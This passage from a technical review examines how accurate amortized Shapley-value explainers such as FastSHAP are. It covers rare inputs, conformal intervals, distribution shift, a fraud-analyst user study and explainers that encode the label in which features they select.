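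Failure on the rare class alone can't explain an average as low as 0.198. Nearly all the test modules are ordinary, so the explainer must have ranked the features badly on those. Alkhatib and Boström also trained explainers directly on converged KernelSHAP values. The correlation on MC1 was 0.208 with squared error as the loss and 0.723 with cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the values and ignores their size. Cosine similarity gave ordinary modules as much weight as the others, which probably explains the improvement. Covert and colleagues saw a similar improvement in rankings when they rescaled the labels for Banzhaf values.

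The explanations for defective modules may have had lower squared error than those for modules without defects. We can't check, because the paper doesn't report errors separately for the two groups.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) reports the average and spread of FastSHAP's accuracy on 25 datasets, with neural networks as the explained models. It measures accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect explanation and 0 for one that gives every feature the true average value. R² was 0.986 ± 0.010 on the Higgs physics data, −0.024 ± 9.964 on MC1 and 0.274 ± 1.616 on PC2.

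The second number appears, from its size, to be the standard deviation across inputs. If so, a few inputs on MC1 must have extremely low scores, because R² can't exceed 1. For example, an explainer with an R² of 1 on 99% of inputs and about −97 on the remaining 1% would produce nearly the same figures. The real explainer's average rank correlation was 0.638, so it was not perfect on the other inputs, but its average R² clearly depends on a small number of inputs.

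A very negative R² doesn't always mean a large error. R² depends on the squared error divided by the variation among the true values, which can be tiny. Suppose an ordinary payment has Shapley values of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and the explainer outputs 0.06, −0.05 and −0.01. No value is off by more than 0.05, yet R² is −24. The same errors on the suspicious payment from the fraud game would give an R² of 0.94. The extreme inputs on MC1 could therefore be modules whose Shapley values are all close to zero.

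The predictions that FastSHAP was explaining on MC1 can be explained, however. The paper's own method, ViaSHAP, is a model that first outputs Shapley values and then adds them up to make its prediction. Its values reached an R² of 0.881 ± 0.346 for those predictions.

The nearest evidence on minority groups comes from other kinds of explanation. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested simple models that imitate a classifier, either around one input or across all inputs. They often imitated it significantly less accurately for disadvantaged groups, by up to 21% compared with the average. An amortized explainer could have the same weakness because it is also fitted to minimize average error, but it learns a different target, so the gap could be much larger or smaller.

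*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes averaging a quality measure within each group and testing whether the averages differ. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures the largest gap between any group and the overall average, and the average gap between groups. Both methods would work with an explainer's distance from reference values as the quality measure. Researchers could apply them to the Adult dataset, which they already use and which records sex and race. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison by group for an amortized explainer, or errors by class or for rare combinations of features.

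### Training on fewer examples

Experiments with small training sets offer some indirect evidence about rare inputs, which have few similar training examples. Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on between 5% and 95% of the Imagenette training photographs. With 25%, FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods by a wide margin on inclusion and exclusion tests, and with 10% it remained competitive.

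Ten percent of the full training set of 9,469 photographs is about 950, or roughly 95 for each of the ten classes if the subset is balanced. That small number is encouraging, but the explainer started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the larger collection that Imagenette's classes come from, so it already had useful features for recognising these objects. The experiment also shrank the whole dataset rather than a single class. A class with 95 photographs among thousands of others would influence training far less than one that makes up a tenth of the data. The scores don't measure the distance from exact Shapley values either.

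Alkhatib and Boström measured accuracy against converged KernelSHAP values. Across their ten datasets, their cosine-trained explainer had an average rank correlation of 0.74 when trained on all the data and 0.68 when trained on 15% of it. FastSHAP averaged 0.60 when trained on all the data. With less data, the cosine-trained explainer's correlation fell most on Higgs, from 0.721 to 0.580, and least on PC2 and Elevators, by less than 0.03. Accuracy on kinds of input that occurred only a few times in the full set could still have fallen without much effect on these averages.

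### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

A warning signal ranks explanations by risk but doesn't measure how large an error could be. Conformal prediction, a general method for turning past errors into intervals, can provide that estimate. The user computes the explainer's errors on calibration inputs with known Shapley values, finds the size that 95% of the errors stay below, and forms an interval extending that far above and below each new output. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, the intervals contain the true values at least 95% of the time.

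*Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) computed a separate prediction interval for each feature's Shapley value on 30 tabular datasets. The explained models were boosted trees, and the TreeSHAP algorithm supplied their true Shapley values. On Adult, a neural explainer's intervals for the ten most important features spanned on average about 10% of the range of each feature's Shapley values. On Madelon, which has 500 features, they spanned 59%, too wide to be of much use. Training a separate boosted-tree explainer for each feature gave narrower intervals on nearly every dataset.

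The guarantee is again an average over inputs. If one kind of payment makes up 1% of inputs, the intervals could miss the true value on every one of those payments and still reach 95% overall by covering 96% of the rest. The guarantee also applies to each feature separately. With 12 features at 95% each, all 12 intervals could be right at once for as few as 40% of inputs.

The team also tried to give harder inputs wider intervals. One version scaled each interval by the input's distance from its nearest neighbours. If isolated inputs have larger errors, this scaling should narrow the intervals for other inputs and reduce the average width. For the neural explainer, the average width fell on 22 of the 30 datasets and rose on eight, including the credit card fraud data. The paper's statistical test, which compared ten versions at once, found no significant difference. The results are consistent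 with unusual combinations of features being somewhat harder to explain, but the effect is probably small on most of these datasets.

In *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) predict how similar a whole approximate explanation is to the true one and put an interval around that prediction. A user can then reject any explanation whose similarity might be too low. The method resembles the second network in *Selective Explanations* and adds a guarantee. Alkhatib and colleagues reported tight intervals on 20 public datasets, but this guarantee also holds only on average over inputs.

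For images, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, keep the highest-ranked parts of an image, hide the rest, and guarantee that the classifier still predicts the same class at least, say, 95% of the time. They use calibration images to set the cutoff. Among five explainers on six datasets, FastSHAP generally needed the smallest regions, while KernelSHAP needed much larger ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on accurate Shapley values, because even random scores would satisfy it if the method kept nearly the whole image. The informative result is therefore the size of the region, which measures much the same thing as an insertion test.

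The limits from *Verified SHAP* hold no matter how rare the input is, but computing them requires analysing the explained model for each explanation, and amortized explainers are meant to avoid that kind of work.

Calibrating separately on a rare group takes less computation. A 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 calibration inputs from the group, and more inputs make it more stable. Only members of the group need reference values. Monteiro Paes and colleagues took 20 hours on one GPU to compute reference values for 4,000 Yelp reviews, or 18 seconds per review. At that speed, 100 reviews of a rare kind would take half an hour. Groups that nobody has defined are harder to check, but testing the explainer on the inputs farthest from their nearest neighbours would at least show whether it does worse on them.

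## Distribution shift and updated models

Almost all the error figures so far come from inputs that resemble the explainer's training data. After deployment, new kinds of input may arrive, the background population used to fill in hidden features may change, or engineers may update the explained model. Only the first can leave the correct Shapley values unchanged.

Suppose the shop starts selling abroad and receives payments unlike any it had before. The correct Shapley values for any given payment stay the same with a fixed baseline, or with a marginal value function that keeps its old background rows. But the explainer now has to output those values for payments that its training didn't cover.

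If the background rows change too, so do the correct values. In the fraud game, nearly all background payments had a "no" for every feature, which gave values of 0.4 for the card, 0.2 for the hour and 0 for the address. If a promotion then attracts new customers and half of all payments use a card that is new to the shop, the average score with nothing visible rises from 0 to 0.15, and with only the hour visible it rises from 0.1 to 0.35. The correct values become 0.2 for the card, 0.25 for the hour and 0 for the address. The payment and the fraud model have not changed, but the hour now ranks first because new cards have become common. The same problem arises with a baseline of column averages, like the one Jethani and colleagues tested, if the shop recomputes the averages. Keeping the old background avoids this, but then the explanations compare each payment with a customer base the shop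 no longer has.

With a conditional value function, a change in the correlations between features is enough to change the Shapley values. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a linear model with normally distributed features. For example, if a model adds two standardized features, and an input has a value of 2 for the first and 0 for the second, the Shapley values are 2 and 0 when the features are uncorrelated. If the correlation rises to 0.5, they become 2.5 and −0.5, because the first feature now raises the expected value of the second to 1, and its actual value is still 0.

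Updating the explained model changes the correct values directly. Suppose the shop's new fraud model still scores the payment 0.6, but now adds 0.2 for the card, 0.1 for the hour and 0.3 for the address. The old explainer still outputs 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These values add up to 0.6, so they would pass an efficiency check, even though the explainer assigns 0 to the address, which is now the most important feature.

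Sampling on the explained model survives all three changes without retraining, because it computes each explanation from scratch. Sampling through a surrogate is less robust:

| Change | Correct values for the same input | Sampling on the explained model | Sampling through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Same, if the value function stays fixed | Works, though some inputs may need longer runs | May fail on inputs unlike the surrogate's training data |
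| New background population | Usually change | Works with the new background rows | Needs a retrained surrogate |
| Updated explained model | Usually change | Works with the new model | Needs a retrained surrogate |

### How much the error can grow

For new inputs, there is a simple guarantee. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the old data, q(x) its probability in the new data, and e(x) the explainer's error on it. If the explained model and the value function stay the same, so does e(x), and

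new mean error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × e(x) ≤ R × old mean error

where R is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x). For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

Suppose one group grows from 1% to 20% of payments, while the mix within the group and within the rest stays the same. The ratio of new share to old is 20 for the group and 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, for the rest. The mean error can therefore grow at most twentyfold. The mean squared error has the same bound, so the root mean squared error can grow by a factor of at most √20, or about 4.5.

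The mean error would rise twentyfold only if all the old error came from that group. In the earlier example, the error was 20 on 1% of inputs and 1 on the rest, for a mean of 1.19. When the group grows to 20% of inputs, the mean rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, about four times as much, while the bound is 23.8. If the group's error were the same as the error on other inputs, the mean wouldn't change. Measuring the group's error separately is much more useful than the bound because it gives the new mean exactly.

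The coverage of conformal intervals can also fall. If 95% intervals miss the true value for every payment in the group but cover it for 96% of the others, overall coverage drops to 0.8 × 0.96, or about 77%, once the group makes up a fifth of payments.

If an input never appears in training, so that p(x) is zero but q(x) is not, the ratio is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error. The old mean error then contains no information about e(x). Adding a single new payment method is enough to cause this. The explainer may still do well if the new payments resemble old ones in the ways that matter, but the bound doesn't measure that resemblance. Even a tiny shift can make the bound infinite. If a feature follows a bell curve and its mean moves slightly, the ratio grows without limit in the tail, even though the typical error may hardly change.

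### Tests on other datasets

Published claims that explainers generalize are mostly about held-out data. The "external" images that Covert and colleagues used to test their explainers were the 1,963 ImageNette test images, which show the same ten classes as the training images. They are a fair test of whether an explainer memorized its training set, but they involve no distribution shift.

Yang and colleagues tested transfer by training a sentiment classifier and its explainer on Yelp reviews, then applying both to SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The classifier stayed fixed while the inputs changed. The explainer's rank correlation with permutation sampling over 25 orders was about 0.50 on SST-2, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KernelSHAP with 100 subsets reached 0.46 on SST-2 and took 1.6 seconds per text, while the explainer took 0.017 seconds.

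The fall from 0.61 to 0.50 may understate the damage from the shift, because SST-2 seems to be an easier dataset than Yelp. On Yelp, KernelSHAP reached only 0.24 with twice as many subsets. SST-2's film-review sentences are much shorter than Yelp's restaurant reviews, and sampling works better on short texts. An explainer trained on SST-2 would have shown whether short texts are also easier for explainers, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. They advise against explaining predictions on out-of-domain data without verification.

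Yang and colleagues also used explanations to adapt a classifier from MNLI sentence pairs to MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The adapted classifier reached 68.0% accuracy with the explainer's values, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's, and 67.3% when every word was given the same value. The task therefore hardly depends on the explanations, although they take the result as a sign that the explainer generalizes.

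Evidence from images is harder to interpret because the explained model changes along with the inputs. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ImageNet to classify images and attribute its predictions in the same pass. They tested it on ten other datasets, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. The reference values were KernelSHAP explanations of a separate classifier for each dataset. The network's attributions had an average rank correlation of 0.197 with these values, compared with 0.242 for networks trained on explanations from the target dataset. Roughly four of its ten highest-ranked patches, out of 49, were also in the reference's top ten, compared with five for the networks trained on the target dataset and about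 two expected by chance.

The loss from transfer looks small here too, but the reference values are very noisy. They came from KernelSHAP with only 500 subsets per image, and a second run of the same length matched only about 3.5 of the top ten patches. Yoshikawa and colleagues transferred the ability to explain by taking the difference in weights between ImageNet models trained with and without explanations and adding it to each target classifier. As a control, they shuffled the training explanations so that each image came with another image's explanation. The transferred networks still kept 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. Most of the improvement in rank correlation can therefore come from a general pattern that doesn't depend on the image, perhaps a preference for central patches.

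### Explainers for an older model

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *TVE*, come closer to testing a stale explainer. They trained ViT Shapley on ImageNet and used it without retraining to explain classifiers for three smaller datasets. The classes in one of these, Imagenette, come from ImageNet, so the main change there was in the model being explained. They measured how much predictions fell when they removed the patches ranked as important, and when they removed those ranked as unimportant. With a ViT-Base classifier on Imagenette, both scores were 0.25. A random ranking would also give two similar scores, so these explanations had little value. With a DeiT-Base classifier, the ranking looked slightly better than random on two of the three datasets.

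This was a severe test because the new classifiers had different output classes as well as different weights. A routine monthly update would probably change the Shapley values less.

Wang and colleagues' own explainer doesn't need retraining when only the final classifier is replaced. It predicts the image representations that the main part of the network would produce with only one patch and its neighbors visible, and with those patches hidden, then passes both through the current classifier. When the team fine-tuned the entire explained model, the unchanged explainer still got removal scores close to those of a version trained for one more epoch. However, this explainer doesn't estimate Shapley values, so the result may not carry over to explainers that do.

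The weight-difference method of Yoshikawa and colleagues also adapts an explainer to a new classifier without new explanations. It raised the overlap in the top ten patches to about 4.4, from about 4.1 when the ImageNet network was used unchanged. The two approaches did not differ statistically significantly on four of the five measures of explanation quality.

### When the reference is out of date

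A long sampling run that uses an old surrogate can hide these failures. In the earlier conditional example, where new cards and new addresses always occurred together, the correct values for card, hour and address were 0.183, 0.233 and 0.183. Suppose gift deliveries become popular. New addresses are still rare, but only one in five now comes with a new card. The correct expected score given only a new address falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and the correct values become 0.357, 0.207 and 0.037.

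A surrogate trained on the old payments still outputs 0.3. An explainer and a long KernelSHAP run that both use it would therefore agree on the old values, which rank the hour above the card and give the address five times its correct value. Retraining the surrogate on recent payments would correct the KernelSHAP reference. Retraining requires the explained model's scores and enough examples of the new combinations, but no fraud labels.

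### Detecting shift from the explanations

Some monitoring systems use changes in Shapley values as a warning of shift. Mougan and colleagues compute Shapley values for held-out old inputs and for new inputs, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. They score the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new explanation as more likely to be new than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them, and a higher value suggests that the explained model is responding to different things in the new data. The method doesn't need labels for the new data.

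Comparing explanations works well for some shifts. When only the correlation between two synthetic features changed, the AUC had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.01 for a test of each input feature on its own. Comparing the model's predictions did nearly as well, at 0.97. When the researchers added a growing share of an ethnic group missing from the training data, the simple input test did as well as the explanations. The explanations can also point to a cause. For an income model trained on Californian data, Puerto Rico stood out most among the regions tested, and place of birth contributed most to the difference.

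The method relies on efficiency, which ensures that any change in the prediction appears in the values, and on ignored features getting zero. Mougan and colleagues used tree models and computed the values from the models themselves. An amortized explainer can satisfy efficiency through the correction, but nothing guarantees a zero for an ignored feature. If the fraud model ignores the address but the explainer gives unfamiliar addresses a value of 0.1, the monitor wrongly reports that the model has started using the address. The alarm does correctly show that the inputs have changed, since a fixed network's output distribution can't change unless its inputs do.

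The explainer can also make a monitor miss a change in the fraud model. Without the efficiency correction, the explainer's outputs depend only on the input, so updating the fraud model doesn't change them and the monitor detects nothing. With the correction, a score that rises by 0.3 adds 0.1 to each of the three features' attributions, whichever feature caused the rise. A monitor can avoid both problems by estimating Shapley values through sampling on the explained model. It only has to compare distributions, so a few hundred inputs may be enough.

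Even accurate explanations can fail to reveal a problem. If fraudsters change tactics without changing the model's inputs, the Shapley values stay the same. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) simulates a data error in which patients' weights switch from kilograms to pounds. The explanations of a mortality model's predictions kept roughly their usual shape, so the error was hard to spot. Attributing the model's loss instead of its output made the error easier to see, but calculating the loss requires knowing which patients died.

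### A test that would measure the loss of accuracy

To measure the effect of new inputs, researchers should keep the explained model and the value function fixed. They could then compute reference values for a few hundred shifted inputs by sampling on the explained model, and compare the explainer's error on these inputs with its error on old ones. Training a second explainer on the shifted data would show whether those inputs are simply harder to explain. Researchers could also use the average old explanation as the prediction for every input to see how much agreement comes from a general pattern, which is the problem that the shuffled images revealed.

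*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) tests other kinds of explanation, but its design is useful here. It changes the correlations, means or variances of synthetic features by increasing amounts and measures how much the explanations' fidelity drops. To test an updated model, researchers would keep the inputs fixed and replace only the explained model. To test a new background population, they would replace only the rows that fill in hidden features.

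Nobody seems to have published such a test for an amortized Shapley explainer on tabular data. The Yelp experiment keeps the explained model fixed, but it covers one pair of text datasets and reports only an average rank correlation. There also appear to be no studies that change only the model or only the background and then compare the explainer's output with fresh sampled estimates. The size of the resulting errors is unknown.

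## Evidence from fraud analysts

Errors in Shapley values do practical harm when people act on them. In an April 2026 paper, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, analyze 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some with explanations from amortized explainers and some without. They mainly wanted to compare definitions of the Shapley value, but they also checked their explainers against KernelSHAP.

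### Eight explainers of unequal accuracy

The five datasets cover maternal health (6 features), census incomes (10), German loan applicants (20), home-equity credit (22) and card payments from a real fraud-detection system (54). The team trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on each, and explained both under eight value functions. These include the marginal and conditional versions and two with fixed baselines, zeros and column averages. The uniform version draws hidden values evenly from a fixed range, while the joint-marginal version draws each hidden feature separately from its own column. The counterfactual version takes hidden values from altered inputs that reach a chosen score. The filtered conditional version uses only background rows whose scores fall in a chosen range, such as payments the model scores as safe. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*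 (2021) found that the same transaction gets different explanations depending on whether the background contains only normal payments or only frauds.

Amortized explainers met the millisecond time limits of live risk systems. They also computed explanations for all eight value functions in the same way, so that any difference between the explanations would come from how the value functions are defined. That works only if the explainers are about equally accurate for all eight.

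The table gives the share of KernelSHAP's highest-ranked features that the explainers also found:

| Value function | Top feature | Top three | Top five | Average error rank (1 = lowest, 8 = highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 90% | 90% | 91% | 3.41 |
| Filtered conditional | 90% | 88% | 89% | 3.73 |
| Uniform | 86% | 85% | 86% | 5.00 |
| Mean baseline | 83% | 85% | 87% | 3.46 |
| Joint-marginal | 82% | 82% | 84% | 3.15 |
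| Marginal | 80% | 84% | 86% | 3.57 |
| Conditional | 63% | 72% | 78% | 6.24 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 63% | 70% | 7.46 |

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the explainers were highly faithful for all eight definitions, and that the differences between them therefore reflect the definitions and not approximation error. This is reasonable for the zero baseline and the filtered conditional version. But the explainer's top feature differed from KernelSHAP's in one case out of five with the marginal version, more than a third with the conditional version, and almost half with the counterfactual version.

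The top-five figures are higher partly because they are easier to achieve by chance. On the maternal health data, picking five of the six features at random would score 83%. Across the five datasets, random guessing would average 38% for the top five and 8% for the top feature, so even the counterfactual explainer had learned a good deal.

The paper also describes the errors as low, but it gives squared errors only as ranks among the eight versions. The counterfactual explainer nearly always ranked worst, but the ranks don't show whether the errors were large or small. The claim of high fidelity would be easier to judge with figures like those in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which reports an R² of 0.963 and a rank correlation of 0.954 with KernelSHAP, on datasets with few features, for a network that predicts and explains in the same pass.

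Some of the mismatches may be minor. If the top two features have nearly equal Shapley values and the network swaps them, that counts as a complete miss for the top feature. Near-ties may be common with the conditional version because it divides credit among correlated features, as it did with the card and the address in the earlier fraud example. Noise in the KernelSHAP reference would also lower the scores, and the paper doesn't report how closely two reference runs agree. Still, the conditional and counterfactual explainers also rank worst on squared error, which near-ties don't explain.

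Other parts of the design probably make the explainers look more accurate than they would be in live use. The averages include logistic regression, whose Shapley values should be easier to learn because its features interact little. The team also removed most of the normal payments from the fraud data, leaving one fraud for every ten normal payments. The mix is different in live use, so the average error could differ.

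### Effects of the definition and of the explainer

Explainer errors can change properties that the study attributes to the value functions, such as sparsity, the concentration of an explanation on a few features. The study measures sparsity by dividing the sum of the absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so a lower result means a sparser explanation. In the three-feature fraud game, the exact values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give 1.34. An explainer that outputs 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05 gives 1.48, so its error alone makes the explanation look less sparse.

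Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the conditional explanations as dense and sensitive to small changes in the input, and the counterfactual ones as dense and unstable. These two versions have the least accurate explainer networks, so part of the difference may come from the networks. The bias could also go the other way, because a network that smooths over a tree model's thresholds may give more stable explanations than the exact Shapley values would.

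The team already had KernelSHAP reference values for each definition. If they calculated sparsity and the insertion and deletion scores from those values as well, they would see how much the explainers contributed. For boosted trees with the marginal value function, a version of TreeSHAP could supply exact values.

### What changed for the participants

Participants saw the model's risk score and the input's raw data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, along with short sentences generated from those values. After each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

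Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Three quarters of the participants reported moderate or high knowledge of machine learning, but for every dataset, most said they were unfamiliar with its subject.

The next table lists the value functions in the same order as before. An odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision, a "clear" rating or a higher confidence level. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation:

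| Value function | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

No value function reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the joint-marginal version, the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.74 for the odds ratio. At those limits, an analyst who is right 80% of the time without explanations would be right 76% to 87% of the time with them. For the marginal version, the interval is about 0.53 to 1.09, which would put the same analyst at 68% to 81%. The study therefore can't rule out a useful gain from the joint-marginal version or a serious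 loss from the marginal version.

Explainer errors are probably not the main reason for the lack of improvement. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), which predates FastSHAP, tested SHAP explanations with 159 participants. It also found no significant difference in how well they handled alerts, and the model's confidence score remained their main source of evidence.

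The effect on confidence was clearer. The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions each raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The uniform version had almost no effect and the marginal version's effect was within the margin of error, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence. Their finding of no meaningful effect on review time holds for the slowest reviews, but the median review took 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with the uniform version, both of which participants found confusing.

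The paper warns of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. When the model's score was further from the truth, the odds of a correct decision fell sharply (odds ratio 0.19), while confidence fell much less (0.80). This suggests that participants often followed wrong scores. However, the published results don't show the effect of wrong scores separately with and without explanations, so we can't tell whether explanations made this more common.

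The team then tested whether the usual quality scores predicted how participants rated individual explanations, adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. Better insertion and deletion scores were not associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. One possible reason is that the scores depend on all the features (up to 54), while participants saw only four.

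The three versions whose explainers most often found the right top feature in the accuracy check were the only three that participants rated as more confusing than average, and the two least accurate versions raised confidence the most. The versions differed in value function as well as explainer accuracy, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong explanations. The mean baseline raised confidence almost as much as the two least accurate versions, even though its explainer found the top feature in 83% of cases. Still, inaccuracy might have raised confidence if poorly trained explainers favor features that are important on average, because participants might find a familiar list reassuring.

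### Whether analysts would notice an error

The study varied the value function but didn't deliberately vary the explainer's accuracy. No group saw KernelSHAP values instead of the explainer's output for the same cases and value function. The results therefore don't measure whether analysts notice a wrong explanation or whether it affects their decisions.

Analysts would find it hard to notice an error in the predicted Shapley values. If a shop's explainer swaps the values for the card and the hour, the analyst still sees a night-time payment with a new card. Both are plausible reasons for suspicion, and the raw data doesn't show which one the model relied on more. The analyst may correctly block the payment but tell the customer the wrong main reason.

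A direct test would show participants either the explainer's output or the reference values at random, using cases in which their top features differ. If the 3,735 reviews were spread evenly over the eight value functions and the control, each condition had about 415. Dividing the same number between two conditions would roughly halve the standard error of the comparison. The test should also ask participants which feature influenced the model most, because they can make a correct decision without understanding the reason for the score.

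### Other applications

Published accuracy checks of amortized explainers in working systems are hard to find, possibly in part because many fraud and security systems use tree models, for which TreeSHAP is exact and fast. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding accounts that launder money. The system uses TreeSHAP to calculate values for 280 features and passes the top ten to a language model, which writes a summary for analysts. In network security, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a review that found that TreeSHAP is the dominant method for explaining ensemble models in industrial systems.

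The most relevant accuracy check in network security is a simulation in *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026), which used military network records from a 1999 competition, with 31 features per connection. Each day, Napolitano and Cagliero retrained a neural network to detect attacks, along with its explainers, and applied them to the next day's connections. Over seven days, FastSHAP's L2 distance from the reference values ranged from 0.028 to 0.033. Their own explainer, which learns the surrogate and the Shapley values in a single network, ranged from 0.023 to 0.028. The distance for permutation sampling stayed near 0.002, so FastSHAP's was 13 to 17 times as large.

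Explainer error may not account for all of that gap. When exact values took too much computation, Napolitano and Cagliero used an unbiased version of KernelSHAP as the reference. They describe it as filling hidden features from 128 other rows, which gives marginal values, whereas FastSHAP learned from a surrogate trained to approximate conditional values. If the reference for the network data used those settings, part of the distance comes from the difference between marginal and conditional values. Running KernelSHAP on FastSHAP's own surrogate would show how much comes from the explainer.

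## The explainer as an unexplained model

An amortized explainer is itself an unexplained neural network. When it attributes 0.4 of a fraud score to the card, an analyst can't trace that number any more easily than the score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that any explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be an equivalent model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time and the user can't tell which tenth is wrong, the user can't trust any of it. There are also two models to troubleshoot instead of one, or three in FastSHAP's default setup, where the surrogate can be at fault too.

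Part of this argument doesn't fit Shapley values, because they are not meant to reproduce the model's output. In the three-feature fraud game, the card's exact Shapley value is 0.4, but the model outputs 0.3 when only the card is present. The value is still correct because it is a precisely defined average. Rudin suggests calling such outputs summaries of predictions, which describes Shapley values well. But the argument about the wrong tenth applies fully to a network that predicts those summaries.

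The objection is strongest if the network has mainly learned what explanations usually look like. Suppose 95% of a fraud model's high scores come from a new card being used at night. An explainer that always attributes two thirds of the score to the card and one third to the hour would be roughly right on those payments, and its values would always add up to the score. It would be wrong on the 5% that the model flagged for other reasons, and an analyst would have no reason to suspect it. Real explainers are not this crude, but the experiment with shuffled training explanations showed that a general pattern can account for most of an apparent gain in rank correlation.

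### Explanations that encode the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that a learned explainer can score well without explaining anything. Some of the same researchers later developed FastSHAP. The paper studies explainers that select a few features instead of estimating Shapley values. In two such methods, L2X and INVASE, a selector network chooses which features to show, and a predictor network predicts the label from those features alone. The two networks train together and are rewarded when the prediction is correct.

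This lets the selector signal the answer to the predictor through its choice of which features to show. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a selector that sees a patient's whole record and shows the predictor the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair color if it isn't. Neither feature's value helps predict pneumonia, but the predictor can learn to predict pneumonia whenever it is shown a height, whatever that height is.

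Jethani and colleagues prove that one selected feature is enough to encode the label if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while giving the predictor a single pixel.

Their check, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with a separately trained evaluator. During the evaluator's training, each pixel is hidden with probability one half, whatever the image shows. The pattern of hidden pixels therefore carries no information about the digit, and the evaluator can't learn a code. The table also includes their own selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way, and BASE-X, a jointly trained version of it:

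| | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so the pixel L2X selected provided almost no evidence. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays and also preferred REAL-X, which had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method.

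EVAL-X can miss subtler codes, as another example, adapted here from Puli and colleagues, shows. Suppose a blood test determines which of two scans matters. If the test is abnormal, the outcome matches the heart scan 90% of the time, and if it is normal, the outcome matches the chest X-ray 90% of the time. Each of the three results is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A selector uses the blood test to choose the relevant scan and shows only that scan. An evaluator given only the heart scan assigns the matching outcome a probability of 0.7, because it has no information about whether that scan matters. But its prediction is right 90% of the time, since the selector shows the heart scan only when it matters. That is as accurate as a prediction from all three results, even though the explanation omits the blood test.

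The evaluator's log-likelihood does drop, from −0.33 for the full record to −0.44 for the explanation that encodes. But showing only the blood test, which hides nothing that influenced the selection, scores −0.69, so the explanation that encodes still scores higher under EVAL-X. This example also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict but use different measures. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, report that explanations which encode the label can get optimal EVAL-X scores on accuracy and a ranking measure, while Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with an optimal log-likelihood score does not encode.

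Puli and colleagues also found that REAL-X itself encodes, meaning that its choice of features reveals information about the label beyond the features' values. When they limited REAL-X to one of four image patches, it never selected the patch that determined which of the others mattered. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for this extra information.

### Why Shapley explainers can't use the same code

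Jethani and colleagues fix FastSHAP's value function before they train the explainer, so no second network learns to decode the explainer's output. Their surrogate learns from random masks, much like the EVAL-X evaluator. The explainer's loss compares sums of the explainer's values with the value function's outputs on random subsets.

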